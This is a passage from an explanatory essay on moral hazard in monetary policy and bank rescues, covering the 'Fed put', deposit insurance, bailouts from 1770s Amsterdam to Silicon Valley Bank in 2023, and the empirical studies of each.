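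Between 1994 and 2008, a 10% fall in share prices between meetings predicted a rate cut of 0.32 percentage points at the next meeting and 1.27 points after a year. Rises in share prices mostly did not predict rate changes, so the response was one-sided. No such pattern appears in the data from 1982 to 1993, although large falls were almost as common. The pattern therefore seems to have begun several years after the 1987 crash, which is usually given as its first example.

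The economists Roberto Rigobon and Brian Sack had estimated the effect of share prices on policy from daily market movements. Their method gives a much weaker result, implying that a 5% fall in shares lowered the rate by only 0.02 percentage points in 1994–2008. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen explain that this method captures only the cuts investors foresee, whereas the Federal Reserve often eased gradually and by more than investors expected. This reconciles the weaker estimate with their finding but weakens the case for moral hazard, because investors cannot have taken extra risk in anticipation of cuts they did not expect.

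Most of the Fed's response to falling share prices came through its staff's growth forecasts. Share prices explained 4% of the changes in the staff's growth forecast for the next quarter before 1994 and 33% afterwards. When Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen added the staff's forecasts to their equation for predicting rate changes, the effect of falling share prices shrank by 69% and was no longer statistically significant.

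The staff might still have been reacting to the same news as investors, rather than to share prices. To check, Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen read the minutes of 184 meetings between 1994 and 2016 and classified all 975 mentions of the stock market. The minutes averaged under two negative mentions, but contained about six more than usual after a 10% fall in the market. Negative mentions predicted rate cuts, even when the researchers counted only committee members' remarks, but positive mentions did not predict increases.

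The minutes also show why members cared about the stock market. They describe it as affecting the economy in 38% of mentions, and as a sign of where the economy is heading in only 8%. Most of the rest just describe recent prices. The most common reason for concern was the market's effect on household spending. In 2007 American households owned shares worth $17.8 trillion, so a 10% fall would have cost them $1.78 trillion. If people spend 4 cents less for each dollar they lose, spending drops by $71 billion, or about half a per cent of GDP. The meeting transcripts show the same pattern in remarks by Greenspan, Bernanke and Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2018. Several of Greenspan's remarks suggested that the market affected policy directly, and some showed reluctance to admit it.

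Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen then asked whether the staff cut their forecasts by too much. They compared the change after a 10% fall in shares with the change in private forecasts and with what later happened:

| Since 1994, after a 10% fall in shares | Growth over a year (percentage points) | Unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff forecasts | −0.96 | +0.47 |
| Professional forecasters | −0.88 | +0.54 |
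| Actual results | −0.97 | +0.62 |

The staff's forecasts look about right. Falling share prices predicted weak growth just as well before 1994, when the staff's forecasts barely responded to them, so the stronger response since then may partly have corrected an earlier mistake.

However, the comparison tests forecasts, and a committee with perfect forecasts could still cut rates too far. The committee also responded more to worse growth forecasts than to better ones. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen attribute this to low and stable inflation, which gave the committee little reason to raise rates in good times. In the published version, *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021), they say there was little overreaction "in an ex post sense", meaning that the response was reasonable once shares had fallen. This leaves open whether the expectation of such a response had helped to push share prices up.

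### What policymakers and investors made of it

The committee's members knew about the moral-hazard argument but seldom acted on it. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found only 13 explicit mentions of a put in the transcripts up to 2013, seven of them in 2007. Bernanke and two other governors, Donald Kohn and Frederic Mishkin, denied that the Federal Reserve was following such a policy. The minutes from 1994 to 2016 contain 70 passages about easy policy encouraging risk-taking. The minutes use a fixed scale of words for how many members share a view, and the strongest used in these passages was "many", which appeared once. Of 2,102 votes between 1994 and 2018, 97 were dissents, and only 25 of those were based on this concern. Fear of moral hazard is therefore unlikely to have stopped the committee from cutting rates.

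Investors were less certain about the put than critics assume. Newspapers wrote about it most in 2007 and 2018, when the coverage was in effect about whether a fairly new chair would behave like the last one. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen also checked who borrowed more when stock option prices implied a calm market. Securities dealers did so up to and during the financial crisis, but the relation disappears when later years are included. Households and the financial sector as a whole showed no such pattern. Even the dealers' borrowing is weak evidence that people borrowed because they expected a rescue, since dealers might have borrowed more in calm markets simply because their risk limits allowed it.

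### March 2020 and afterwards

In February and March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, American shares fell by a third in under five weeks. If the Federal Reserve had responded as it did in 1994–2008, it would have cut rates by more than four percentage points, but its main rate was only about 1.6%. It cut the rate almost to zero in two emergency decisions and then had to use other tools.

Investors who needed cash were selling even US government bonds, which usually gain value in a panic. The sellers included hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to profit from small price gaps between these bonds and futures contracts on them. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds within about a month. On 23 March it also announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and it later set the limit at $750 billion. Companies' borrowing costs fell immediately, weeks before the first purchase,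 and the Federal Reserve bought only about $14 billion of corporate bonds.

This came closer to a true put than anything Greenspan did, because the Federal Reserve offered to buy the assets themselves. The offer was so effective that the Fed hardly had to buy any. The economist Robert Hetzel still objected. In the summary of his paper, reproduced in The Money Illusion's *Robert Hetzel on Fed policy and moral hazard*, he argues that violent price movements did not mean private markets had lost the ability to judge risk. The purchases cost little, so if Hetzel is right, the main harm would be that companies and their lenders learned to expect such support. By 2024 hedge funds had rebuilt their trade in government bonds on a larger scale than before the panic. They may have been counting on the Fed, but the government had also issued far more bonds and other investors wanted more futures.

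Anyone who relied on the put in 2022 lost money. American shares fell by about a quarter between January and October, and the Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to above 4% over the year because inflation had reached 9%. In April 2025 shares fell nearly 19% from their peak after President Trump announced new tariffs, but the Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged until September. It then cut three times by December because the job market was weakening, though share prices were near record highs. The Federal Reserve's tendency to cut rates after shares fall, which Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen measured, may therefore have depended on low inflation.

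The next Federal Reserve chair will again have to show investors what to expect. In January 2026 Trump chose Kevin Warsh, a former governor, to succeed Jerome Powell. Warsh had complained in 2016 that the Fed depended more on asset prices than on economic data.

### Can easing after a crash be harmless?

Bornstein and Lorenzoni (2016), in *Moral Hazard Misconceptions*, describe the usual argument that the Federal Reserve provides a form of insurance by lowering rates when asset prices fall. On this view, the insurance creates moral hazard, so banks borrow more and governments need stricter rules on borrowing. Bornstein and Lorenzoni accept that people may borrow more but deny that the extra borrowing must be excessive.

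In their model some people lend and others borrow against an uncertain future income. After bad news the borrowers have to cut their spending. Prices do not adjust immediately, so if the central bank leaves its interest rate alone, total spending falls and people who never borrowed lose income. No single borrower has a noticeable effect on total spending, so borrowers ignore this harm when deciding how much to borrow. As a result, they borrow too much when the central bank does nothing.

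When the central bank cuts its rate, the lenders have less reason to save, so they spend more. If the cut is large enough, their extra spending replaces what the borrowers have stopped spending, and nobody else loses income. People who expect such a cut may borrow more beforehand, but their borrowing no longer harms bystanders.

Suppose an extra loan is worth 3 to a borrower, after allowing for the borrower's own risks, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a crash in which it would cost other people 50 in lost income. The average loss to others is 5, so the loan does more harm than good, yet the borrower takes it. If easing prevents the lost income, only the gain of 3 remains. In cases like this, a central bank that responds strongly to crashes reduces the need for limits on borrowing, which is the opposite of the usual conclusion.

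Jeanne (2016), in *Bornstein and Lorenzoni's "Moral Hazard Misconceptions"*, illustrates the point with venture capital. Investors in start-ups share the founders' losses, which protects founders from debtors' prison and encourages them to take risks. The usual moral hazard argument would imply that governments should ban venture capital.

The argument is correct that a rise in borrowing is not enough to show that a put does harm, but it works only if a rate cut can undo all the damage. A central bank whose rate is already near zero cannot cut enough, as in 2008 and 2020. In 2022, a cut would have made inflation worse. A lower rate also does not always stop a bank run or forced sales. Borrowers still ignore whatever damage remains, and there will be more of it if the hope of easing has led them to borrow more.

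Rate cuts also help every bank at the same time. A bank in trouble can expect a cut only if many others are in trouble too. The economists Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole showed in 2012 that this gives banks a reason to take the same risks as other banks, which makes the crash harder to undo.

### Low rates and riskier loans

Easing might also encourage risk-taking once interest rates are low, whether or not anybody expected the easing. Banks that earn little on safe assets may look for higher returns on riskier ones. This is hard to test because a rate cut also changes borrowers. Firms apply for different loans, and their finances improve as interest payments fall.

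*Hazardous Times for Monetary Policy* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2014) separated the two with records from the Spanish central bank. The records cover loan applications that firms made between 2002 and 2008 to banks they were not already borrowing from, and whether each bank agreed. Spanish data were useful because the European Central Bank sets interest rates for the whole euro area, so a cut was not simply a response to Spanish conditions. The paper compared applications that the same firm made to different banks in the same month, so any difference in the answers had to come from the banks.

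When the overnight interest rate fell by one percentage point, banks with little capital increased their lending to firms that had recently failed to repay a loan by more than better-capitalized banks did. Their probability of approving a loan rose by 8% more, and the amount they lent by 18% more. They asked for less collateral, and the loans were 5% more likely to default later. Nearly all banks lent more to risky firms, but the effect was stronger where owners had less of their own money at stake, as moral hazard would predict. Lower long-term interest rates had no such effect.

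In a companion study, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) found that banks make riskier loans after a period of low rates, but that low rates during the life of a loan make default less likely. Easing after a crash therefore prevents some defaults on old loans but also leads banks to make some bad new ones. The most dangerous sequence is a long period of low rates followed by a sharp rise. The United States went through this sequence when the Federal Reserve raised its rate from 1% in 2004 to 5.25% in 2006.

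A central bank may also want more lending to risky firms in a slump, when banks refuse loans that would be worth making. Bottero, Minoiu and colleagues (2020), in *Expansionary Yet Different*, studied the negative interest rates that the European Central Bank introduced after the euro crisis. The banks most exposed to these rates held less cash and lent more to risky firms at lower rates, with sizable effects on the firms' activity. These banks took more risk, but some of the extra lending was part of the recovery that the policy was meant to produce.

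These studies support the weak claim well when the cause is low interest rates, but much less when it is an expected rescue. They also show a possible link in the middle claim, since riskier loans default more often, but a few more defaults are not a banking crisis. Spain did have a severe crisis after 2008, mostly because of property lending, but one country's crisis cannot show how much low interest rates contributed. None of the studies tests the strong claim, which would require comparing the later losses with the recessions that the rate cuts of 1998, 2001 and 2020 prevented or shortened. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen's results suggest that the falls in share prices that prompted those cuts were a real threat to growth.

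## Bailouts, guarantees and moral hazard

A deposit guarantee or the bailout of one bank covers the losses of particular people, whereas an interest-rate cut helps borrowers everywhere. Guarantees and bailouts should therefore change the behavior of the people they protect more than the hope of a rate cut does. Their effects are also easier to study, because governments have sometimes protected one group of banks and left similar banks in the same towns unprotected.

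### One bank and two assets

Suppose a bank has 10 of equity and 90 of deposits, on which it pays no interest. It can buy a safe asset that will be worth 104 in a year, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80. The risky asset is worth only 100 on average, so the safe one is the better investment. But the owners have limited liability, so they can lose no more than the 10 they put in.

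| | Safe asset | Risky asset, good year | Risky asset, bad year | Risky asset, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the asset | 104 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| Owners' share if deposits are insured | 14 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Insurer's payment | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Owners' share if depositors are uninsured and see the risk | 14 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

With insured deposits, the owners expect 14 from the safe asset and 15 from the risky one, so they choose the risky one even though it is the worse asset. On average, they gain 1 and the insurer loses 5.

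Uninsured depositors who see the risk will not accept a promise of 90. They would get back only 80 in a bad year, so they ask for 100 in a good one, which gives them 90 on average. The owners' expected return from the risky asset then drops to 10, so they buy the safe one. Economists call this pressure from creditors market discipline. It works only if creditors can see what the bank buys. Otherwise, the bank can still gain by collecting deposits on a promise of 90 and then switching to the risky asset.

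The temptation depends on leverage. If the owners supplied 12 of the 100 instead of 10, they would value the two assets equally, and with more equity they would prefer the safe one. Losses strengthen the temptation by reducing equity. Once equity has shrunk to 2, the owners expect 6 from the safe asset and 11 from the risky one, so a nearly insolvent bank has the most reason to gamble. Many American savings and loan associations were in this position in the early 1980s, when regulators let them stay open, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

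An insurer could also remove the temptation by charging the bank 5 for holding the risky asset and nothing for holding the safe one. To do this, the insurer would have to see the risk, which was also difficult for the depositors.

There is an argument that guarantees can make banks more careful. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, trace it to Michael Keeley, who pointed out in 1990 that a bank with good future profits has more to lose by failing. Suppose staying in business is worth a further 4 to the owners. The safe asset is then worth 18 to them and the risky one 17, because with the risky asset they lose the business half the time. A guarantee lets a bank borrow more cheaply, which raises its future profits and gives it more to lose.

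This effect disappears if the owners expect to keep the business after a rescue. In the example, they return to the risky asset once they think such a rescue is more than 50% likely. Paying off the depositors and closing the bank therefore harms incentives less than a bailout that lets the owners keep it. Because the two effects of a guarantee oppose each other, theory alone can't settle even the weak claim.

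### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

A government could try to avoid the problem by announcing that it will never rescue a bank. Suppose that a large bank's failure would do damage of 30 and a rescue would cost 10. If bankers believe the announcement, the bank fails once in fifty years, and the average yearly cost is 0.6. If they expect a rescue, they take more risk, the bank gets into trouble once in ten years, and the average yearly cost is 1. So the government does better if bankers believe the promise. But once the bank is failing, a rescue costs less than a failure, so the government rescues it. Bankers can work this out in advance, so the promise doesn't change what they do.

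Economists call this a commitment problem. Dam and Koetter (2011) argue in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* that a bank that is too big to fail gets saved whatever the regulator announced beforehand. In their model, the regulator's only defence is to keep banks uncertain about which of them it would save. American officials let Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September 2008, but a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG.

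A promise not to bail out banks is easier to believe if their failure does less damage. If regulators could close the bank in the example at a cost of 8 instead of 30, they would rather close it than pay 10 to save it. Many of the reforms since 2008 follow this reasoning and require the largest banks to plan for their own closure and to issue bonds whose holders take losses first.

### The advantage of failing together

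In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Farhi and Tirole showed why banks copy one another's risks. In their model, a bank can keep cash in reserve, or invest everything and rely on short-term loans that it must renew. In a crisis, the authorities cannot tell exactly which banks need help, so they use a broad measure such as very low interest rates, which helps all banks but has harmful side effects.

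Suppose there are ten banks, each failure does damage of 5, and the blunt tool costs 20. The authorities will act if five banks are in trouble but not if one is. A bank that keeps no reserve while the other nine do will get no help. But if the other nine keep none, the rescue makes the tenth bank's reserve useless, and it gives up profit by holding one. A bank's best choice therefore depends on what it thinks the others will do, and the banks can remain all careful or all reckless.

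This can make crises more frequent even if no single bank becomes more likely to get into trouble. If each of the ten banks has a 10% chance of trouble in a year, and their troubles are unrelated, five or more will be in trouble together about once in 600 years. If all ten hold the same assets, that happens once in ten years. A supervisor who examines the banks one at a time would see no difference between the two cases. Banks have one reason to hold different assets, since a survivor can buy its failed rivals' loans cheaply and take over their customers, but a rescue removes that reward too.

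Here theory supports the middle claim as well as the weak one. The evidence from real guarantees mostly concerns the weak one.

### Deposit insurance in the farm states

Between 1907 and 1917 eight American states passed laws to insure deposits at state-chartered banks. The Supreme Court ruled that federally chartered banks, known as national banks, could not join, so insured and uninsured banks competed in the same towns. In *Stealing Deposits*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) collected the balance sheets of almost 11,000 banks in these and neighbouring states between 1900 and 1920. They compared changes at insured banks with changes at national banks in the same state and at state banks in places without insurance. A farm boom that lifted every bank in a state, or a trend that favoured state banks everywhere, would therefore not count as an effect of insurance.

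Insurance raised a bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by about 25%, relative to those comparisons. It lowered the ratio of cash to assets by 3.5 percentage points and the ratio of capital to assets by 2.6 points. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed insurance laws in 1909 that did not take effect, and state banks there made no unusual gains on national banks until working schemes began in 1911 and 1916. If a local upswing had produced both the laws and the growth, the gains should have come earlier.

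Depositors also behaved as the example predicts. Among uninsured state banks, they moved their money towards those with more capital and away from those that had lent heavily. Among insured banks, capital and lending hardly affected where depositors put their money, especially from 1914 onwards.

The change after 1914 matters because crop prices almost doubled during the First World War. Most of the effect of insurance came from counties whose crops had risen in price, where banks could lend to farmers who were buying land and planting more. In the pre-war data alone, insurance lowered banks' cash reserves by only 0.4 percentage points of assets, so an economist studying those reserves in 1913 might reasonably have concluded that the guarantee was almost harmless.

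Crop prices collapsed after 1920. All the insurance schemes stopped paying during the 1920s, and depositors lost money in every state except Texas. Insured banks had gained deposits and loans relative to their competitors, but they lost that lead by 1922 and had fallen behind by 1926. Among the experiments with guarantees, this is the best evidence for the middle claim, because the same banks that expanded their lending more also had the worse bust.

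But the schemes were unusually weak. The states did not back the funds, which charged member banks a small percentage of their deposits. Strong banks escaped by taking federal charters, which left the weak ones to pay for one another. The effects were smaller in Kansas, where joining was voluntary, than in the states where it was compulsory. Calomiris and Jaremski also discuss researchers who dispute the findings. Felipe Aldunate compared three pairs of states and found that insured banks gained deposits but did not take more risk or fail more often. Calomiris and Jaremski think his sample was too small and covered too few years. Ching-Yi Chung and Gary Richardson found no link between insurance and the number of banks that suspended payments in the 1920s, though they found an unusual rise in suspensions due to mismanagement before the collapse.

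### Rescues in Germany without public money

Banks' own associations, as well as governments, can bail them out. In Germany, these associations run insurance funds that can put capital into a troubled member. Dam and Koetter studied these rescues using the central bank's confidential records for 3,517 banks between 1995 and 2006. In an average year, about 8% of banks were officially classed as distressed, meaning they would not have survived without support. About three-quarters of these received capital, and the funds arranged mergers for the rest.

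Every rescued bank was already in trouble, so simply comparing rescued banks with others would not show whether expecting a rescue makes banks take more risk. Dam and Koetter first used the distressed banks to estimate what made a rescue likely, including local circumstances that should not affect how much risk a bank takes. For example, rescues were less common around state elections and more common in states where the funds had often rescued banks before. Dam and Koetter then used these estimates to work out how much reason each bank had to expect a rescue, and checked whether banks with more reason got into trouble more often.

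Raising the expected chance of rescue from a fairly low 38% to a fairly high 89% increased the yearly chance of distress from 6.2% to 9.9%. The published version, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), reports a rise from 6.6% to 9.4%. The effect is large, but the estimate is reliable only if the local circumstances have no other connection with risk. A state with many past rescues may have had many careless banks. Dam and Koetter allowed for bankruptcies, growth and unemployment in each state, but they could not measure carelessness directly.

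They also found that supervisors' warnings had no effect on moral hazard and that fines had a modest one. Only measures aimed at the managers themselves, such as dismissal, clearly reduced it. This fits the worked example, in which the hope of keeping the business after a rescue brings the temptation back.

### The end of the savings banks' guarantee

Germany also provides a case in which a guarantee was removed. Local governments owned the savings banks and guaranteed their debts, and commercial banks complained that this was unfair competition. On 17 July 2001, after a lawsuit, the European Union ordered an end to the guarantee. Since no banking crisis prompted the decision, Gropp and colleagues could study the effect of the guarantee separately from the effects of a crisis. They had the accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks for 1996 to 2006.

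After the decision, the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers and applied stricter standards to new ones. The average borrower's score on a standard measure of creditworthiness improved by 7.7%, and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. The remaining borrowers paid interest rates 0.88 percentage points higher, although they were safer. (The interest-rate estimate is less firm than the others, because another working-paper version, *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, gives 0.46 points.) Banks that had gained most from the guarantee changed most. German banks that had never had it did not change in this way, even though they went through the same recession in 2002–03.

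The result supports the weak claim well, but it does not show that the loans the guarantee had encouraged were bad. Some firms that lost credit may have had good projects, and the savings banks had a legal duty to provide easy credit to local firms. Germany had no major financial crisis in those years, so the study provides no evidence on the middle claim.

The Landesbanken, the large regional banks that served the savings banks, lost their guarantee under the same decision but could issue guaranteed bonds until 2005. Hainz and her co-authors found that, compared with private banks that had never been protected, the Landesbanken lent to riskier borrowers after 2001. The increase was largest at those that stood to lose the most future profit, as Keeley's argument predicts. They had less to protect and could still borrow with the government's backing. Several Landesbanken needed rescuing in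 2007–09. The way a government ends a guarantee can therefore affect how much risk banks take.

### American capital in 2008

In October 2008 the US Treasury started buying shares in banks through the Capital Purchase Program, which invested $205 billion in 707 institutions. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, used the filings of publicly traded banks to identify which had applied and which the government had turned down. The government approved 329 of the 416 applicants in their sample. They left out the seventeen largest institutions, which the authorities had handled differently.

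They then followed approved and denied banks of similar size and financial health through to the end of 2010. These are the changes at approved banks relative to denied ones:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Capital as a share of assets | +13.6% |
| Average interest yield on loans | +23.1% |
| Holdings of risky securities | +6.8% |
| Holdings of low-risk securities | −11.2% |
| Estimated risk of default | +21.4% |

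Approved banks became 4.9 percentage points more likely to grant a mortgage that was large relative to the borrower's income, though their total lending did not noticeably increase. The capital rules did not capture most of this shift because they group assets into broad classes, and a bank that replaces a safer borrower with a riskier one in the same class needs no additional capital. The approved banks looked safer by the official ratios, but their share prices and earnings became more volatile.

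Duchin and Sosyura have evidence against the explanations that the government pushed banks to make such loans or that banks spotted bargains in a panicked market. Fifty-one banks won approval but declined the money, which freed them from its conditions, and approved banks that did not receive funds increased their risk about as much as similar banks that did. The approved banks also later wrote off more loans, which suggests that they had not found bargains. Approval was a sign that the government thought a bank worth saving, so approved banks may have expected help next time, whether or not they had received funds.

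The comparison with denied banks is the weak point, because the Treasury rejected banks that regulators considered unhealthy, and regulators normally press such banks to cut their risks. The share of risky mortgages rose at approved banks and fell at denied ones, so part of the gap comes from the decline at denied banks. Duchin and Sosyura tried to address this by using banks' connections to politicians on the House finance committees to predict approval. They found similar results, but banks with such connections may differ in other ways.

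German evidence suggests that the terms of a rescue matter. Duchin and Sosyura cite a study by Allen Berger and co-authors, who found that German banks generally took less risk after a capital injection. The German funds imposed capital on the weakest banks and then monitored them closely, whereas American banks applied voluntarily and could treat approval as an endorsement. The finding is compatible with Dam and Koetter's because they measured how banks behave when they expect a rescue. Esade's *Risky business* describes work by Del Viva and co-authors on American bailouts over a longer period, 1980 to 2014. They also concluded that bailouts encourage risk-taking, and compared the shares of rescued banks to lottery tickets.

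### Did bankers see the crisis coming?

If bankers before 2008 had known they were taking reckless risks with other people's money, they should have limited their own exposure. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz tested this in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011). At the end of 2006, the average bank chief executive in their sample held shares and options in the bank worth about eight times a year's pay. These executives did not sell before the crisis, and they lost at least $30 million each on average. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake in the share price did no better than others, and perhaps slightly worse.

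The losses alone are weaker evidence against moral hazard than people often suppose, because the owners in the worked example lose everything half the time and still prefer the risky asset. Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, so their final losses did not wipe out their earlier gains. The stronger evidence is that chief executives kept shares they could have sold.

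Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong offer a cleaner test of whether optimism or expected rescue explains the boom in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014). They compared the home purchases of 400 mid-level managers who worked in mortgage securitization with those of 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who did not. If the managers had known that house prices were too high, they could have sold or at least put off buying. During the boom, they were more likely than the other groups to buy second homes and move to more expensive houses, though they had no guarantee against a fall in the price of those houses. They seem to have believed in the mortgages they worked with, so for this group optimism explains the boom better than expected rescue does.

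### Why creditors matter even if managers are sincere

Guarantees can do harm even when bankers are sincerely optimistic, because an optimist still needs someone to lend the money. Suppose the manager of the bank in the worked example believes that the risky asset has a two-thirds chance of paying 120, which makes its average payoff about 107, higher than that of the safe asset. Uninsured depositors who put the chance at one half still ask for 100. After paying them, the manager expects 13.3 from the risky asset and 14 from the safe one, and so buys the safe one. With a guarantee, the depositors accept 90, the manager expects 20 from the risky asset, and the bank buys it. The manager has no plan to exploit the insurer, but the guarantee leads the bank to take the risk because sceptical depositors no longer influence the price of its funding.

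One way to test a guarantee's effect is to look at how lenders behave. Gropp and colleagues found that investors demanded higher yields on the savings banks' bonds right after the announcement that the banks would lose their guarantee, while yields in a comparison group did not change. For 2008, Hett and Schmidt studied how closely the value of a firm's debt followed the value of its shares. Creditors who think they could lose money should react when a risky firm's share price falls, and creditors who expect a rescue have less reason to. The link between debt and share values weakened after the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 and almost vanished after Lehman failed in September. The wave of rescues that followed within weeks may explain why Lehman's failure had this effect. The change was greater at investment banks and large financial institutions, and there was nothing comparable at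 other kinds of company.

Governments borrow under a similar expectation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, had started a large loan to Russia in July 1998, but Russia defaulted in August and no further rescue came. Investors had reason to think that other countries would not be rescued either. Dell'Ariccia, Zettelmeyer and Schnabel (2002), in *Moral Hazard and International Crisis Lending*, worked out what should follow if investors had been counting on the IMF. Take a country with a 2% yearly chance of a crisis and another with a 10% chance, and suppose that a crisis costs lenders half their money:

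| Extra interest that lenders require (percentage points) | Safer country | Riskier country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders expect a rescue in 60% of crises | 0.4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Lenders expect no rescue | 1 | 5 | 4 |

When investors lose hope of a rescue, interest rates rise everywhere, especially in riskier countries, so the gap between countries widens. All of this happened after August 1998. *How Do Official Bailouts Affect the Risk of Investing in Emerging Markets?* (2006) concludes that the pattern is consistent with moral hazard among investors, "at least prior to 1998".

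However, investors who became more afraid of every kind of loss that autumn, when Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, would have produced much the same pattern by charging the riskier countries more. The finding also does not mean that taxpayers elsewhere paid for the cheap lending. Countries usually repay the IMF, so if its loans let foreign investors escape losses, the borrowing country's own taxpayers pay.

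### The uninsured depositors of March 2023

American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank. More than 90% of the money in Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit, so market discipline depended on its customers watching what the bank did. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value throughout 2022 as interest rates rose. The losses appeared in its published accounts, yet most depositors did nothing until March 2023, when they rushed to withdraw their money in a bank run.

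On 12 March the American authorities promised to repay all depositors in full at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which regulators had closed that day. They used a legal clause that lets them exceed the deposit insurance limit when a failure threatens the whole system. Shareholders and some bondholders got no protection, and the senior managers lost their jobs. In the terms of the worked example, the authorities covered the deposits but did not let the owners keep the business. The owners of other banks therefore still have much to lose if their banks fail. Large depositors, however, have less reason to check a bank's accounts, because those who had ignored them did as well as those who had read them.

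The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated that covering the uninsured deposits cost about $16 billion. It charged this to other banks, mostly large ones with many uninsured deposits of their own, so taxpayers did not pay directly. But because the charge came afterwards and did not depend on how much risk a bank had taken, it gave no bank a reason to be careful beforehand.

The commitment problem then showed in the public statements of the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, which gave depositors little way to know whether they were insured. On 21 March she told bankers that similar protection could be warranted if smaller banks suffered runs. The next day she told senators that she was not considering blanket insurance for all deposits, and bank shares fell. On 23 March she told a House committee that the government was prepared to act again if necessary.

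Many depositors moved their money to the biggest banks. According to the Federal Reserve's initial figures, deposits at smaller American banks fell by about $120 billion in the week to 15 March 2023, while those at the largest rose by about $67 billion. Depositors may have believed that the government would always save the largest banks. They may also have chosen those banks because stricter rules and a wider spread of customers make them safer even without a rescue.

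### Are the largest banks still too big to fail?

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, *American Economic Review*, 2025) estimates how much creditors still count on a rescue of the largest American banks, those that regulators class as important to the global financial system. It compares borrowing costs for banks equally far from insolvency before and after Lehman's failure. If lenders have charged more since then, they must expect a smaller chance of rescue or a larger loss without one.

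By this measure, borrowing costs rose a great deal and the implied probability of a bailout fell sharply. Berndt and her co-authors think the new rules for closing big banks are working, in that creditors now expect to bear losses. This is good news about the commitment problem, though their method can't easily separate lower expectations of a bailout from a change in how lenders price risk in general. It also compares the years before Lehman with the years after, so it offers little evidence about what creditors learned in 2023.

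Switzerland had a plan for closing Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the global list, by making bondholders absorb its losses. On 19 March 2023, the authorities judged the plan too dangerous to use and instead arranged a takeover of the bank by its rival UBS, with public guarantees. They wiped out 16 billion francs of the riskiest bonds, a larger loss for creditors than most had expected. But holders of the ordinary bonds meant to absorb losses in such a failure lost nothing, and shareholders, who should have lost everything first, received 3 billion francs.

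The estimates and the event therefore concern different creditors. Investors in a big bank's riskiest bonds have good reason to price in a loss, while its large depositors have little reason to, since governments protected all of them in March 2023. In 2025 two American senators proposed raising the insurance limit to $10 million for some business accounts. Banks would then pay a premium for protection that depositors may already expect for free. But unless the premium rose with a bank's risk, it would not change the temptation in the worked example.

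## What lenders learn from small crises and near misses

Critics of stabilization complain that rescues like that of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors stop people from learning, and some compare a small crisis to a vaccination. A small crisis might protect people by leaving them with a memory that makes them cautious, closing the weakest institutions, and showing which assets are bad. A near miss, an event that could have caused a serious loss but did not, can supply the memory and the information but does not close any institutions.

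### A near miss in Amsterdam

In the eighteenth century, rich citizens of Amsterdam lent money to speculators, who pledged English shares as security. If a borrower pledged shares worth 100 for a loan of 80, the price could fall by 20% before the lender was at risk. Koudijs and Voth (2016), in *Leverage and Beliefs*, call this 20% the haircut, the same quantity as Geanakoplos's margin.

In 1771 a syndicate led by the Van Seppenwolde brothers began betting that British East India Company shares would recover, and borrowed to buy nearly 6% of them. The company cut its dividend in September 1772 and the price kept falling. Just after Christmas the syndicate ran out of money to add to its collateral and went bankrupt. The lenders could then sell the shares they held as collateral, but buyers were scarce and most sales took until the end of January. Many lenders recovered their loans with only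 2 or 3% of the shares' value left over, but none of them lost anything.

Koudijs and Voth collected 424 loan contracts from notaries' archives for 1770–75. They compared the lenders who had been forced to sell the syndicate's shares with lenders who had not, looking only at loans against East India shares:

| Average haircut | Before Christmas 1772 | After Christmas 1772 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders exposed to the syndicate | 20.7% | 26.1% |
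| Other lenders | 21.1% | 19.3% |

The exposed lenders' new terms permitted leverage of 3.8 instead of 4.8. The newspapers had covered the bankruptcy, so exposed and unexposed lenders both knew about it, but only those who had nearly lost money became more cautious. Those who had lent the syndicate a great deal changed no more than those who had lent it a little. The unexposed lenders, if anything, took more risk. Loans against East India shares, the riskiest security in the market, rose from about 55% of their loans before the bankruptcy to 88% afterwards.

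The sample after the crisis has only 56 loans, 15 of them from unexposed lenders. In their strictest test, Koudijs and Voth looked at three speculators who borrowed from both exposed and unexposed lenders after the bankruptcy, and still found a gap of about 5 percentage points. The gap seems to have largely closed within two years, but they could not estimate this precisely.

Amsterdam also had a rescue of sorts. On 14 January 1773 the city offered to lend 2 to 3 million guilders against good security. People borrowed only 335,000, but according to the official records the offer ended the panic. Even so, the exposed lenders stayed cautious for months, having already spent two or three weeks not knowing whether they would be repaid.

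### Memories that last for decades

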